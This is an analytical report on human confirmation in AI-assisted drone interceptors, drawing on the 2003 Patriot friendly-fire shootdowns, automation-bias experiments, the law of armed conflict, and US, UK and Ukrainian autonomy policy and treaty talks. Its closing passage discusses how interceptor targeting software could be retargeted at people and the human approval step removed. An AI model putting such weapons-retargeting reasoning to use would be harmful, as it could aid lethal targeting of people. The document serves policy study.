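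Flight plans and reserved corridors need no equipment on the aircraft. They show an interceptor crew where friendly aircraft should be, which is enough to keep interceptors away from a returning fighter that stays on its route. They fail when a pilot has to leave the route or when nobody passes the plan to the crew.

A shared air picture combines tracks from many radars with reports from the units that are flying. It can show that an object took off from a Ukrainian launch site ten minutes ago or crossed the front line from the Russian side. For small drones, this history is probably the most useful evidence of ownership, and no camera on an interceptor can record it. But the picture has to be current, and the software has to detect when two radars are reporting the same aircraft.

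### The same detector in war and in peace

How often an alarm is right depends on what is in the sky as well as on the network. Suppose a network raises an alarm for 95% of hostile objects, which is its recall, and for 5% of all other objects, which is its false-alarm rate. With H hostile objects and F others,

share of alarms that are right = 0.95 × H ÷ (0.95 × H + 0.05 × F)

The table applies this to 1,000 objects in two places. It then adds a person who rejects 80% of the false alarms but also mistakenly rejects 5% of the correct ones.

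| | 990 hostile, 10 others | 10 hostile, 990 others |
|---|---|---|
| Right alarms | 940.5 | 9.5 |
| Wrong alarms | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 99.9% | 16% |
| Right alarms the person accepts | 893.5 | 9.0 |
| Wrong alarms the person accepts | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Share of strikes that are right | 99.99% | 48% |

During a mass raid, nearly every alarm is right even if nobody checks. Where hostile drones are rare, five out of six alarms from the same network are wrong, and more than half the strikes are still wrong after a fairly careful check. A company that measures 99.9% precision over Ukraine therefore cannot promise similar precision to an airport in Denmark.

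Ten hostile objects in a thousand is also a high figure for a city at peace. An airport may go a whole year without an attack, in which case every alarm is false, set off by birds, hobby and police drones, or passenger aircraft. If raising the system's confidence threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and recall to 70%, there would be seven correct alarms and about one false one, but three of the ten hostile drones would go undetected. Airports would do better to check each alarm with other sensors and require positive evidence of hostility before anyone fires.

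This happened to the Patriot air-defence missile system during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence department, counted 41,000 flights by American and allied aircraft in 30 days. In the same period, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and fired on two friendly aircraft. That is only one mistake in about 20,000 flights, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that friendly aircraft accounted for 18% of Patriot's engagements. At the example's 5% false-alarm rate, the friendly flights would have set off about 2,050 alarms.

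### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot's computer classifies the objects its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as a US Army psychologist working on such systems.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen. According to the inquiry summary in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. With about one minute to decide, they checked for an IFF (identification friend or foe) reply, received none and fired.

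The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The missile battery could also have checked a simpler, unencrypted identification signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wide view of the airspace. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them.

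The crew was fully trained, but the training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little emphasis on false alarms. The British board thought that a better view of the airspace would probably have led the crew to recognise a friendly aircraft, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The crew confirmed the computer's mistake because nothing in front of them contradicted it.

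Commanders then added another human check by keeping the launchers on standby, so a battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone made its launchers ready. A Patriot missile still hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala on 2 April and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley attributes this to radar interference, which produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He had forgotten or did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

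The official account is different. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, and that the command centre ordered the launch. Each unit's report made the others "increasingly confident". The summary did not explain how the units could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. Hawley's account does, which makes it more convincing, although he wrote it from memory in a personal essay.

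Both versions are a warning for interceptor crews. If Central Command was right, three groups took their agreement as proof, although none of them had better evidence. If Hawley was right, a person approved a radar track, but the weapon's own sensor selected something else. A MaXon interceptor could hit the wrong drone in the same way.

The Defense Science Board criticised the friend-or-foe system, which had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. It also found that operators had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, although nearly everything around them was friendly. It recommended more operator control, better links between air-defence systems and safe return corridors for aircraft. Only the first is human confirmation, but the other two would give the person confirming something to check against.

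More modern equipment has not ended such mistakes. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Both aviators ejected safely, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a second near miss and reports that a volley of Houthi drones and anti-ship missiles had added to the crews' stress. The Navy released its findings almost a year later, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The case is especially relevant because the crew was defending against drones and had far better sensors than an interceptor crew has.

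### What experiments show about automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, is hard to measure in combat because nobody can repeat an event without the machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for this bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to tell their own military's aircraft from an adversary's by features of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

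In most rounds, participants then received advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. The estimated rate was 25% in the middle of the scale of AI background, compared with 20% at the bottom and 16% at the top. A short introduction to AI could therefore make an operator more trusting than no introduction.

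Switching is not always a mistake, and many participants had little reason to trust their own judgement. On average they got 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Trained pilots should have more confidence in what they see.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. These percentages apparently include rounds in which the advice was right. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

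Even these rates understate how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement, because they include cases where the person had already made the same mistake and had nothing to change. During practice, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were about as accurate, the wrong advice overturned roughly 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the civilians'.

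Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that distrust was more common than automation bias. That figure is probably misleading because it seems to include people who kept an answer that was already right. It is based on almost as many rounds as the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The experiment is better evidence that trained people resist wrong advice than that they ignore correct advice.

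The cadets' training may explain their better result, but so may selection, since they were volunteers from a group that had chosen a military career. They also took the test three years after the civilians. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the civilians hardly reacted to this information. This difference is encouraging for training, and it suggests that armies that measure their software's error rates could usefully share them with operators.

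Neither experiment involved counter-drone operators, and no lives depended on the answers. Interceptor crews may well be more prone to automation bias than the cadets, because their software is right far more often. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the wartime column of the table, an operator would see almost 1,900 correct alarms for each false one, and after a few weeks most people would stop looking closely.

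### When a second judgement helps

Human confirmation adds safety if the person has independent information, enough time, a manageable number of decisions, suitable training and the freedom to refuse. Interceptor crews meet some of these conditions better than others.

*Independent information* matters most. SkyFall's pilot looks at the same camera picture as the network, so a blurred shape is likely to mislead both. If he rejects 20% of the wrong alarms instead of 80%, about 40 wrong strikes remain in the peacetime example instead of 10. The participants in the experiments gave their own answer before receiving advice, but in the demonstration the green square appeared long before the pilot could see the target, so he could not judge it without a suggestion.

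A navigator can provide the missing independent check by looking at the track's history and asking neighbouring units about it. This works only if those units answer and their information is up to date. Designers could also have the software mark an object's position without labelling it a Shahed, so that it still helps the pilot find the object but leaves the pilot to judge what it is.

A pilot has little *time* to decide in a chase and almost none in a head-on interception, as the earlier calculations show. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, several times what a pilot has at close range, and still confirmed the computer's mistake. Extra time helps only if the crew can use it to learn more about the target.

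A crew can have too few decisions to make as well as too many. An American general described having too few to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Ukrainian crews face nightly raids and are more likely to have too many approvals than too few. A crew guarding an airport in peacetime would have too few, and most of its detector's alarms would be false.

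Training has to include cases in which the machine is wrong. Hawley argues that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the rules require. He wants crews to practise "tough cases" and learn from experience when to trust the system. The Army now trains Patriot crews to question the system's classifications, but he reports that similar errors still occur in tests when events don't follow the script.

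The P1-SUN course that Bower and Martire attended is demanding in other ways. Students need 40 out of 50 points in a written test before an instructor who has not taught them grades their flying, and some fail. Bower and Martire's list of skills for the final flight includes assembly, take-off, navigation, arming, detonation and a safe return, but not deciding whether a target is friendly. The training site already has several interceptors in the air, so adding friendly drones and false locks to the exercises would cost little. Instructors could also occasionally insert a fake friendly track during quiet shifts to keep operators in the habit of checking.

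*Freedom to refuse* requires a way to stop and no penalty for using it. Students on the course practise disarming the interceptor and flying it home, so pilots know how to abandon a strike. Whether they feel free to do so depends on their commanders. Ukrainian units publish their kill counts, and a crew judged by kills has a reason to strike when in doubt, while a crew that fears punishment for friendly fire has a reason to refuse. Commanders could reduce both pressures by reviewing doubtful strikes and doubtful refusals in the same way.

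Judged by these conditions, a SkyFall pilot can probably catch a lock on a bird or the wrong object if he gets a clear view in time, but is much less likely to recognise a friendly drone. A MaXon operator, who sees only the track, is more likely to recognise a friendly drone than to catch a lock on a bird or the wrong object. Neither is well placed to catch all five mistakes.

### The cost of a refused strike

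The case against confirmation is strongest during a mass raid. In the wartime example, the person prevents 0.4 wrong strikes but rejects 47 correct ones. If every Shahed he rejected got through, the check would be worthwhile only if a wrong strike did about 120 times as much harm as a missed Shahed. Hitting an airliner might do that much harm, but wasting a $1,000 interceptor would not.

The ratio is lower in practice, because another crew may still shoot down a Shahed that one person has refused to attack. If other crews stopped half of these Shaheds, a wrong strike would need to be only about 60 times as harmful. The ratio also falls if the person makes fewer mistaken refusals than the assumed 5%. But the example leaves out the Shaheds that escape while someone is deciding, and people in the buildings below bear that risk without a say in it.

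The balance is reversed in the peacetime example, where the person prevents about 40 wrong strikes and rejects an average of only 0.5 correct ones. Confirmation is clearly worth having in that case, even if the person is slow and often too cautious.

Withholding permission to fire can also be dangerous, as the Iraq war showed. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the US Air Force stopped letting batteries fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says that such requests often take longer than a ballistic missile allows, so the decision effectively removed Patriot from the fight. No more missiles came, which he calls luck. He considers automation necessary when so many missiles arrive at once that they would overwhelm human operators.

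People also make mistakes that the machine did not. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines this case alongside the airliners shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. An interceptor pilot who is tired after a long night can also make mistakes. According to the report that Low republished, SkyFall's head of autonomy said that skilled interceptor pilots remain on duty around the clock.

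Automating the search and the flying would leave a tired pilot more attention for the decision. An army could also vary the human check by airspace, letting one approval cover many targets only in corridors that commanders have closed to crewed aircraft and friendly drones. Near an airfield or on a fighter's return route, a crew should strike only with positive evidence that the target is hostile. If they cannot get that evidence in time, they should leave the target to another layer of the defence.

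## What do law and military policy require of the human?

The law of armed conflict requires people to judge what they are attacking and whom the attack may harm, and they must be able to make these judgments with the weapon they are using. It does not require a person to approve each strike. Its rules already apply to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, but they are general, so how much a person has to do in practice depends mostly on each country's own policy.

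### One interception under the law

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Ukraine, Russia, Britain and Denmark are parties to it. The United States is not, but it accepts the basic rules on attacks as binding custom. The protocol defines attacks to include violence in defence, so a crew that shoots down a Shahed over its own country carries out an attack in the legal sense.

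Suppose a Shahed is flying at 200 km/h towards a substation in a Ukrainian town, and an interceptor can reach it. Under the rule of *distinction*, soldiers may attack only military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. The crew may destroy the Shahed because it is a weapon, but they must first do everything feasible to check that the target is a military one. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a crew with seconds to decide has to check less than a command post with an hour.

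The principle of distinction requires a crew to tell military aircraft from civilian ones, but not friendly aircraft from enemy ones. A crew that shoots down a Ukrainian fighter by mistake has hit a military aircraft, so the case falls mainly under Ukrainian military law. The rules that diplomats debate therefore mostly don't cover friendly fire. A crew that hits a civilian aeroplane may have broken the protocol if it could have checked the target first.

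*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. That harm includes harm from falling wreckage, which may include an unexploded warhead. In an invented example, a Shahed drone would kill an average of two people if it reached a substation. Shooting it down would kill an average of 0.5 people over the apartment blocks next door, or 0.01 over fields 3 kilometres earlier. Destroying an enemy weapon is a military advantage, though lawyers may disagree about whether the lives saved also count as one. The harm would hardly be excessive even over the apartment blocks.

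The rule on *precautions* also requires the crew to choose, where feasible, the way of attacking that does the least harm to civilians. In the example, that means striking over the fields. The Shahed covers those 3 kilometres in 54 seconds, so if the pilot takes another minute to confirm the target, it will come down on the town instead. More human checking is therefore not always the more careful choice in law.

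The crew must also cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. An operator who sees only a radar track will rarely notice this in time. The protocol does not forbid weapons that cannot be called back after launch, such as the shells and missiles armies have long fired. But an army that could easily send the drone's picture to its operator and chooses not to will find it harder to argue that it did everything feasible.

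### Operator, commander and developer

The protocol places these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An interception usually involves several such people, and the one who presses the button may have the least influence on the outcome.

The operator has to use the available information, break off the attack if that information shows a mistake, and refuse a clearly unlawful order. It would be unreasonable to expect the operator also to estimate in two seconds where the wreckage will fall.

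The commander can make that estimate in advance. A map could mark fields where crews should strike at once, districts where they should wait if the target is likely to fly out of the area, and routes where they need positive evidence that the target is hostile. The commander also decides how many interceptions each operator supervises and whether crews receive flight plans. A commander who asks one operator to approve 300 interceptions in 20 minutes has in effect decided that nobody will check them. A U.S. presidential memorandum of June 2026 keeps commanders at every level personally accountable for their obligations, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

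The *developer* has hardly any direct duties under the protocol, which binds states and their armed forces. An engineer could commit a crime by knowingly helping someone else commit one, but not by unintentionally writing software that makes errors. The state still depends on the developer for information about error rates and known weaknesses, so it has to require that information in the contract. US policy turns some of this into design requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls readily, and that they and their commanders must learn what its automation can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

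### Why an attack drone is the easiest case

An attack drone is easier to leave to software than any other target in the air. It carries no one who could be killed, or who might already be wounded or trying to surrender. A Shahed is a military objective by its nature, so the software does not have to work out how it is being used. People on the ground may also die if the interceptor crew waits.

An interceptor that attacks only Shaheds would satisfy two recommendations from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and is a leading advocate of strict limits on autonomous weapons. In a working paper for the expert talks of August and September 2026, the ICRC recommended that states restrict these weapons to military objectives by nature. ICRC (2026) also recommends a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

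This reasoning assumes that the object is an attack drone, but the software may misidentify it. If the network misclassifies a crewed aeroplane as an uncrewed Shahed, the interceptor could kill the pilot. An army can rely on the argument only where it has another way to rule out crewed aircraft, such as an air corridor closed to them.

It also does not cover every drone. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces fly Mavic quadcopters, which the Chinese company DJI sells in shops. A Mavic is a military objective when a soldier uses it to find targets but not when a farmer uses it to inspect a field, and the two look the same on camera. Software allowed to attack Shaheds by itself should therefore not have the same permission for small quadcopters near a town.

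The law of armed conflict does not apply in a country at peace. A drone over an airport there may belong to a careless hobbyist, and the rules on police use of force and civil aviation govern what anyone may do about it.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This duty applies to each state separately, so Denmark must review an interceptor it buys even if Ukraine has already reviewed it. The article doesn't prescribe a procedure, and states don't have to publish their findings. The United States carries out such reviews under its own policy.

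Reviewers can assess most missiles from their design and test results, and the assessment stays valid for years. For a neural network, they also need to know how often it mistakes birds, friendly drones and crewed aircraft for the target, and under what conditions. A good result in Ukraine is weak evidence of how the network will perform at a peacetime airport in Denmark, where most alarms can be false.

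Russia keeps modifying the Shahed, so developers keep retraining their networks. If a developer releases a new version every month and each review takes 10 days, crews spend a third of their time on the previous version. If each review takes two months, crews are always two versions behind. But an army that reviews only the first version may be using a network that nobody has checked for new mistakes.

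A sensible compromise would be to approve limits within which the developer may change the network. An update could enter service quickly if it did no worse than the reviewed version on a fixed set of test flights, including flights with friendly and crewed aircraft. Adding a new class of target, changing the camera or removing a human approval step would require a full review.

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to get counter-drone systems to American forces sooner. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the department's release. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change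 creates a new risk. The release does not specify whether newly trained weights count as a material change, but they should for an interceptor with a neural network.

The memo also makes requests harder to refuse. An official who rejects one must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, adds that officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". Delay is a risk when drones are flying over military bases, but hasty approval is most likely to lead to wrong strikes at the many bases in the United States, where nearly everything in the air is harmless. The memo does not change the rules on when forces may fire.

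The memo exempts passive sensors and other non-weapon systems from extensive legal review. This makes sense for a microphone, but a ground station that picks targets for interceptors is harder to classify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If reviewers accepted that, they would have to examine the ground station together with the interceptor.

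### American policy on autonomy

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, a defence department policy issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate or require a human in the loop.

The US directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so an interceptor with a human on the loop counts as autonomous.

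A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. This category includes missiles that lock on after launch, if crews use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only the selected target. A MaXon interceptor sent after a lone Shahed would probably qualify. It might not if friendly interceptors were already chasing the same Shahed, because its seeker could find one of them instead. Officials classify a weapon before crews use it, but whether the classification is accurate can depend on how many other aircraft are nearby at the time.

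The 2012 version also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from choosing a new target by itself after losing communications. Under such a rule, a MaXon interceptor that lost contact with its operator could finish the attack the operator had approved but could not switch to another drone.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts from this approval operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against attacks that leave too little time or involve too many weapons for people to handle one by one. The exemption covers only systems that select objects, not people, as targets. The 2023 revision added supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles. An analyst quoted by Breaking Defense thought this change would make armed robots easier to develop. Exempt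 systems still need testing and a legal review.

This exemption fits interceptors that guard an American base during a mass raid well. It less clearly covers interceptors that guard a city, because it is for the local defence of installations, and an interceptor may chase a drone for 15 kilometres. The exemption also requires supervision, which ends when the radio link fails. It suits a ship's gun that fires at missiles at close range better than a weapon that flies away from its supervisor.

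Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. The current administration wants to loosen it. On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

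A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect American and allied troops if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement. Some in Congress want to write parts of the directive into law, so that a defence secretary could not drop them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would require reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons. Like the directive, the bill does not define appropriate human judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of an agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a gap that the spread of AI has exposed.

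American targeting doctrine is also moving away from approval by a person. An unpublished version that the military approved in April 2026 describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV. In reply, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements can both be true because the official was describing the present. However, the official's assurance is stricter than the directive, and the Pentagon could change it without changing the directive.

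It is also unclear how closely the department follows its own guidance. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, questioned one official from each of 10 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Staffing is stronger evidence, since the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

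### British and Ukrainian policy

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting the limits within which it operates, so Britain does not require a person to approve every strike. An interceptor that attacked by itself for half an hour in a closed air corridor might meet this standard, but the same interceptor over London probably would not.

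This wording usefully lets the amount of human involvement vary with the danger. Its weakness is that the ministry judges for itself whether the involvement suits the context. A published list of examples, including one for air defence against drones, would make the policy much easier to test.

Ukraine's laws and policies had no formal definition of autonomy or of an autonomous weapon when CSIS studied them. Officials and companies often used "autonomous" for any uncrewed vehicle, or for one that could navigate or recognise targets by itself. The study found that in practice people kept the decision to attack, while the armed forces aimed for as much autonomy as would help in battle. The study predates the MaXon system, so Ukraine may have adopted a definition since. Resolution No. 310 of March 2026 classifies AI models as military goods, but it governs trade in them, not how soldiers use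 them.

Ukraine is bound by Additional Protocol I, so its crews have legal obligations even without a definition. But the lack of a definition makes it difficult to say when a manufacturer has automated too much. WIY Drones plans to automate detonation, and SkyFall is testing automatic launch. Without one, neither company can point to a rule that its next version must satisfy, and the defence ministry can call very different systems autonomous without contradicting itself.

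### The dispute over a treaty

The main forum for new rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that restricts autonomous weapons and bans those whose effects people cannot predict or that target people directly. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users probably won't know who or what such weapons will strike, or when and where. In 2021, the ICRC also proposed limits on how long a weapon may operate, over what area, and in what situations, for example only where there are no civilians.

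An interceptor does well on most of these tests. It attacks an object, its battery limits how long it can fly, and a commander can limit the area. Its predictability is harder to judge without published rates of false locks. The main difficulty would be a limit on use near civilians, since interceptors are needed to protect people in cities. A treaty would probably need an exception for defence against incoming weapons, with strict conditions to protect other aircraft.

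States that prefer the existing law point out that it covers every weapon and that treaty definitions can become outdated. The Shahed example partly supports them, because the existing rules are clear about the target and workable for wreckage. But the rules are much vaguer about how certain a crew must be and whether it must be able to call off an attack. Each army decides for itself what is feasible, usually in secret. A treaty could at least require them all to answer the same questions.

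The two sides also disagree about whether human control is already a legal duty. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), repeats that autonomous weapons must comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. It also covers "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes a revision that moved this phrase from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move matters because existing law already binds every army, while a new duty would bind only states that accept a new instrument.

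The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Of these, 66 were parties to the convention, just over half of its 128 members.

The convention's review conference in Geneva, which began on 16 November and ended early on 21 November, produced no binding agreement because the convention decides by consensus. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Головне в Україні,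 citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks and that Ukraine was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol.

The conference did agree that the expert group should develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both views are fair. The new task goes further than the group's previous one, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025), but any single member can still block a treaty in 2028.

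In October, 163 states backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. These states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other groups of states did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would take effect sooner, but it would probably leave out Russia and the United States. Ukraine would then have to decide whether to accept limits that Russia rejects. Those limits would restrict interceptors only slightly if the treaty allowed supervised defence against uncrewed weapons.

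### Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose a British company trains a network on Ukrainian images, and a Danish military unit uses it in interceptors that guard an airport. During an alert, one interceptor brings down a private aeroplane. Denmark is at peace, so the case falls under Danish law and the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

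Denmark, as a state, is legally responsible for what its armed forces do, wherever the software came from, and in wartime it would also be responsible under Additional Protocol I. Britain and Ukraine would share that responsibility only if they knowingly helped Denmark break the law, and supplying images or software for air defence does not meet that condition. The British-Ukrainian declaration does not change these responsibilities because it is not legally binding.

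Individual guilt is much harder to establish. The gravest crimes under the protocol require someone to have acted wilfully, and ordinary criminal law usually requires at least serious carelessness. An operator who followed an approved procedure and trusted a tested system has probably committed no crime. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had also followed its procedures, so people can die with no individual to blame even when no neural network is involved. The network makes this problem worse, because the cause of a mistaken strike may lie in training images that neither the Danish unit nor the British company has ever seen.

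The victims' families could sue the company, but they would have to show what went wrong. The EU's AI Act would not help them, because it excludes systems made solely for military purposes. The table lists some possible causes and the records that could reveal them.

| Possible cause | Who could have prevented it | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The training images included no light aircraft | The Ukrainian platform's operator, or the company if it knew of the gap | List of what the training set contained |
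| The confidence threshold was too low for a peaceful sky | The company or the Danish unit | Software settings during the alert |
| A retrained network entered service without a new review | The Danish defence ministry | Review file and version number |
| The aeroplane's flight plan never reached the crew | The air-defence command | Radar and message logs |
| The operator approved the strike without looking | The operator, or a commander who assigned too many approvals | Camera video and the time of each order |

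Several of these causes may occur together. A low threshold is more dangerous when the network was trained without examples of light aircraft, and the operator is less likely to notice the mistake if the flight plan is missing. A court could divide the blame, but only if all the records are preserved and investigators can access them.

Denmark could secure most of this in its purchase contract by requiring the company to keep every version of the network and its test results. But Ukraine holds the first record in the table. Danish investigators would need permission to search a military archive designed to exclude outsiders, and the required licence terms that Asters lists do not include such a right.

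## Can the same data and software be turned against people?

Most of the technology that lets an interceptor find and follow a Shahed would also work in a drone that hunts soldiers. But attacking people requires judgements that attacking a Shahed does not, because a Shahed carries nobody who could surrender, already be wounded or turn out to be a civilian.

### What carries over to the ground

A tracker follows whatever is inside the box it starts with, so it can follow a running man as well as a drone. A developer can keep the same onboard computer and training method, and only has to replace the annotated frames of Shaheds with frames of soldiers. The pilot's screen needs little change. Avengers Labs' dataset includes both infantry and aerial targets, so a developer with access to both would not need a second supplier.

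SkyFall tested its software on a vehicle and on people during the forest exercise in which its interceptor chased a replica Shahed. In the report that Low republished, a pilot marked points near a dark green minivan as it drove in and out of the trees, and the software shifted its aim onto the vehicle. Team members then walked around the clearing pretending to be Russian soldiers. A drone's software detected one of them, call sign "Forest", locked on to him and waited for the pilot to order a strike or stand down.

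The test is good evidence that an interceptor company can make its software target people without much trouble. It gives little evidence of whether the software can recognise an enemy, because Forest was not one. SkyFall has not published how often the software missed a person or chose the wrong one. A human pilot gave the order in the test, but a developer could probably remove that step without retraining the network.

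Software for targeting people also predates AI-assisted interceptors. A photo caption in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* describes a Ukrainian gun turret, tested in December 2023, that uses AI to identify and engage enemy personnel. Development now also moves from targeting people to targeting drones, as Ukrainian ground robots with machine guns use AI to spot small attack drones.

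### What a clear sky makes easier

People on the ground are harder to pick out than a drone against the sky. From directly above, a person is about half a metre wide. At 100 metres, that is 5 or 6 pixels across on the example camera with a 60-degree view, the same as a Shahed's wingspan at 500 metres. A raised hand 10 centimetres wide is about one pixel across at 100 metres.

At 20 metres a soldier's hand covers 5 or 6 pixels, but a drone diving at 100 km/h reaches the soldier 0.7 seconds later. The software would therefore detect a person long before it could detect that the person was surrendering. Unlike an interceptor chasing a Shahed, a quadcopter can hover for a closer look, but hovering makes it easier to shoot down.

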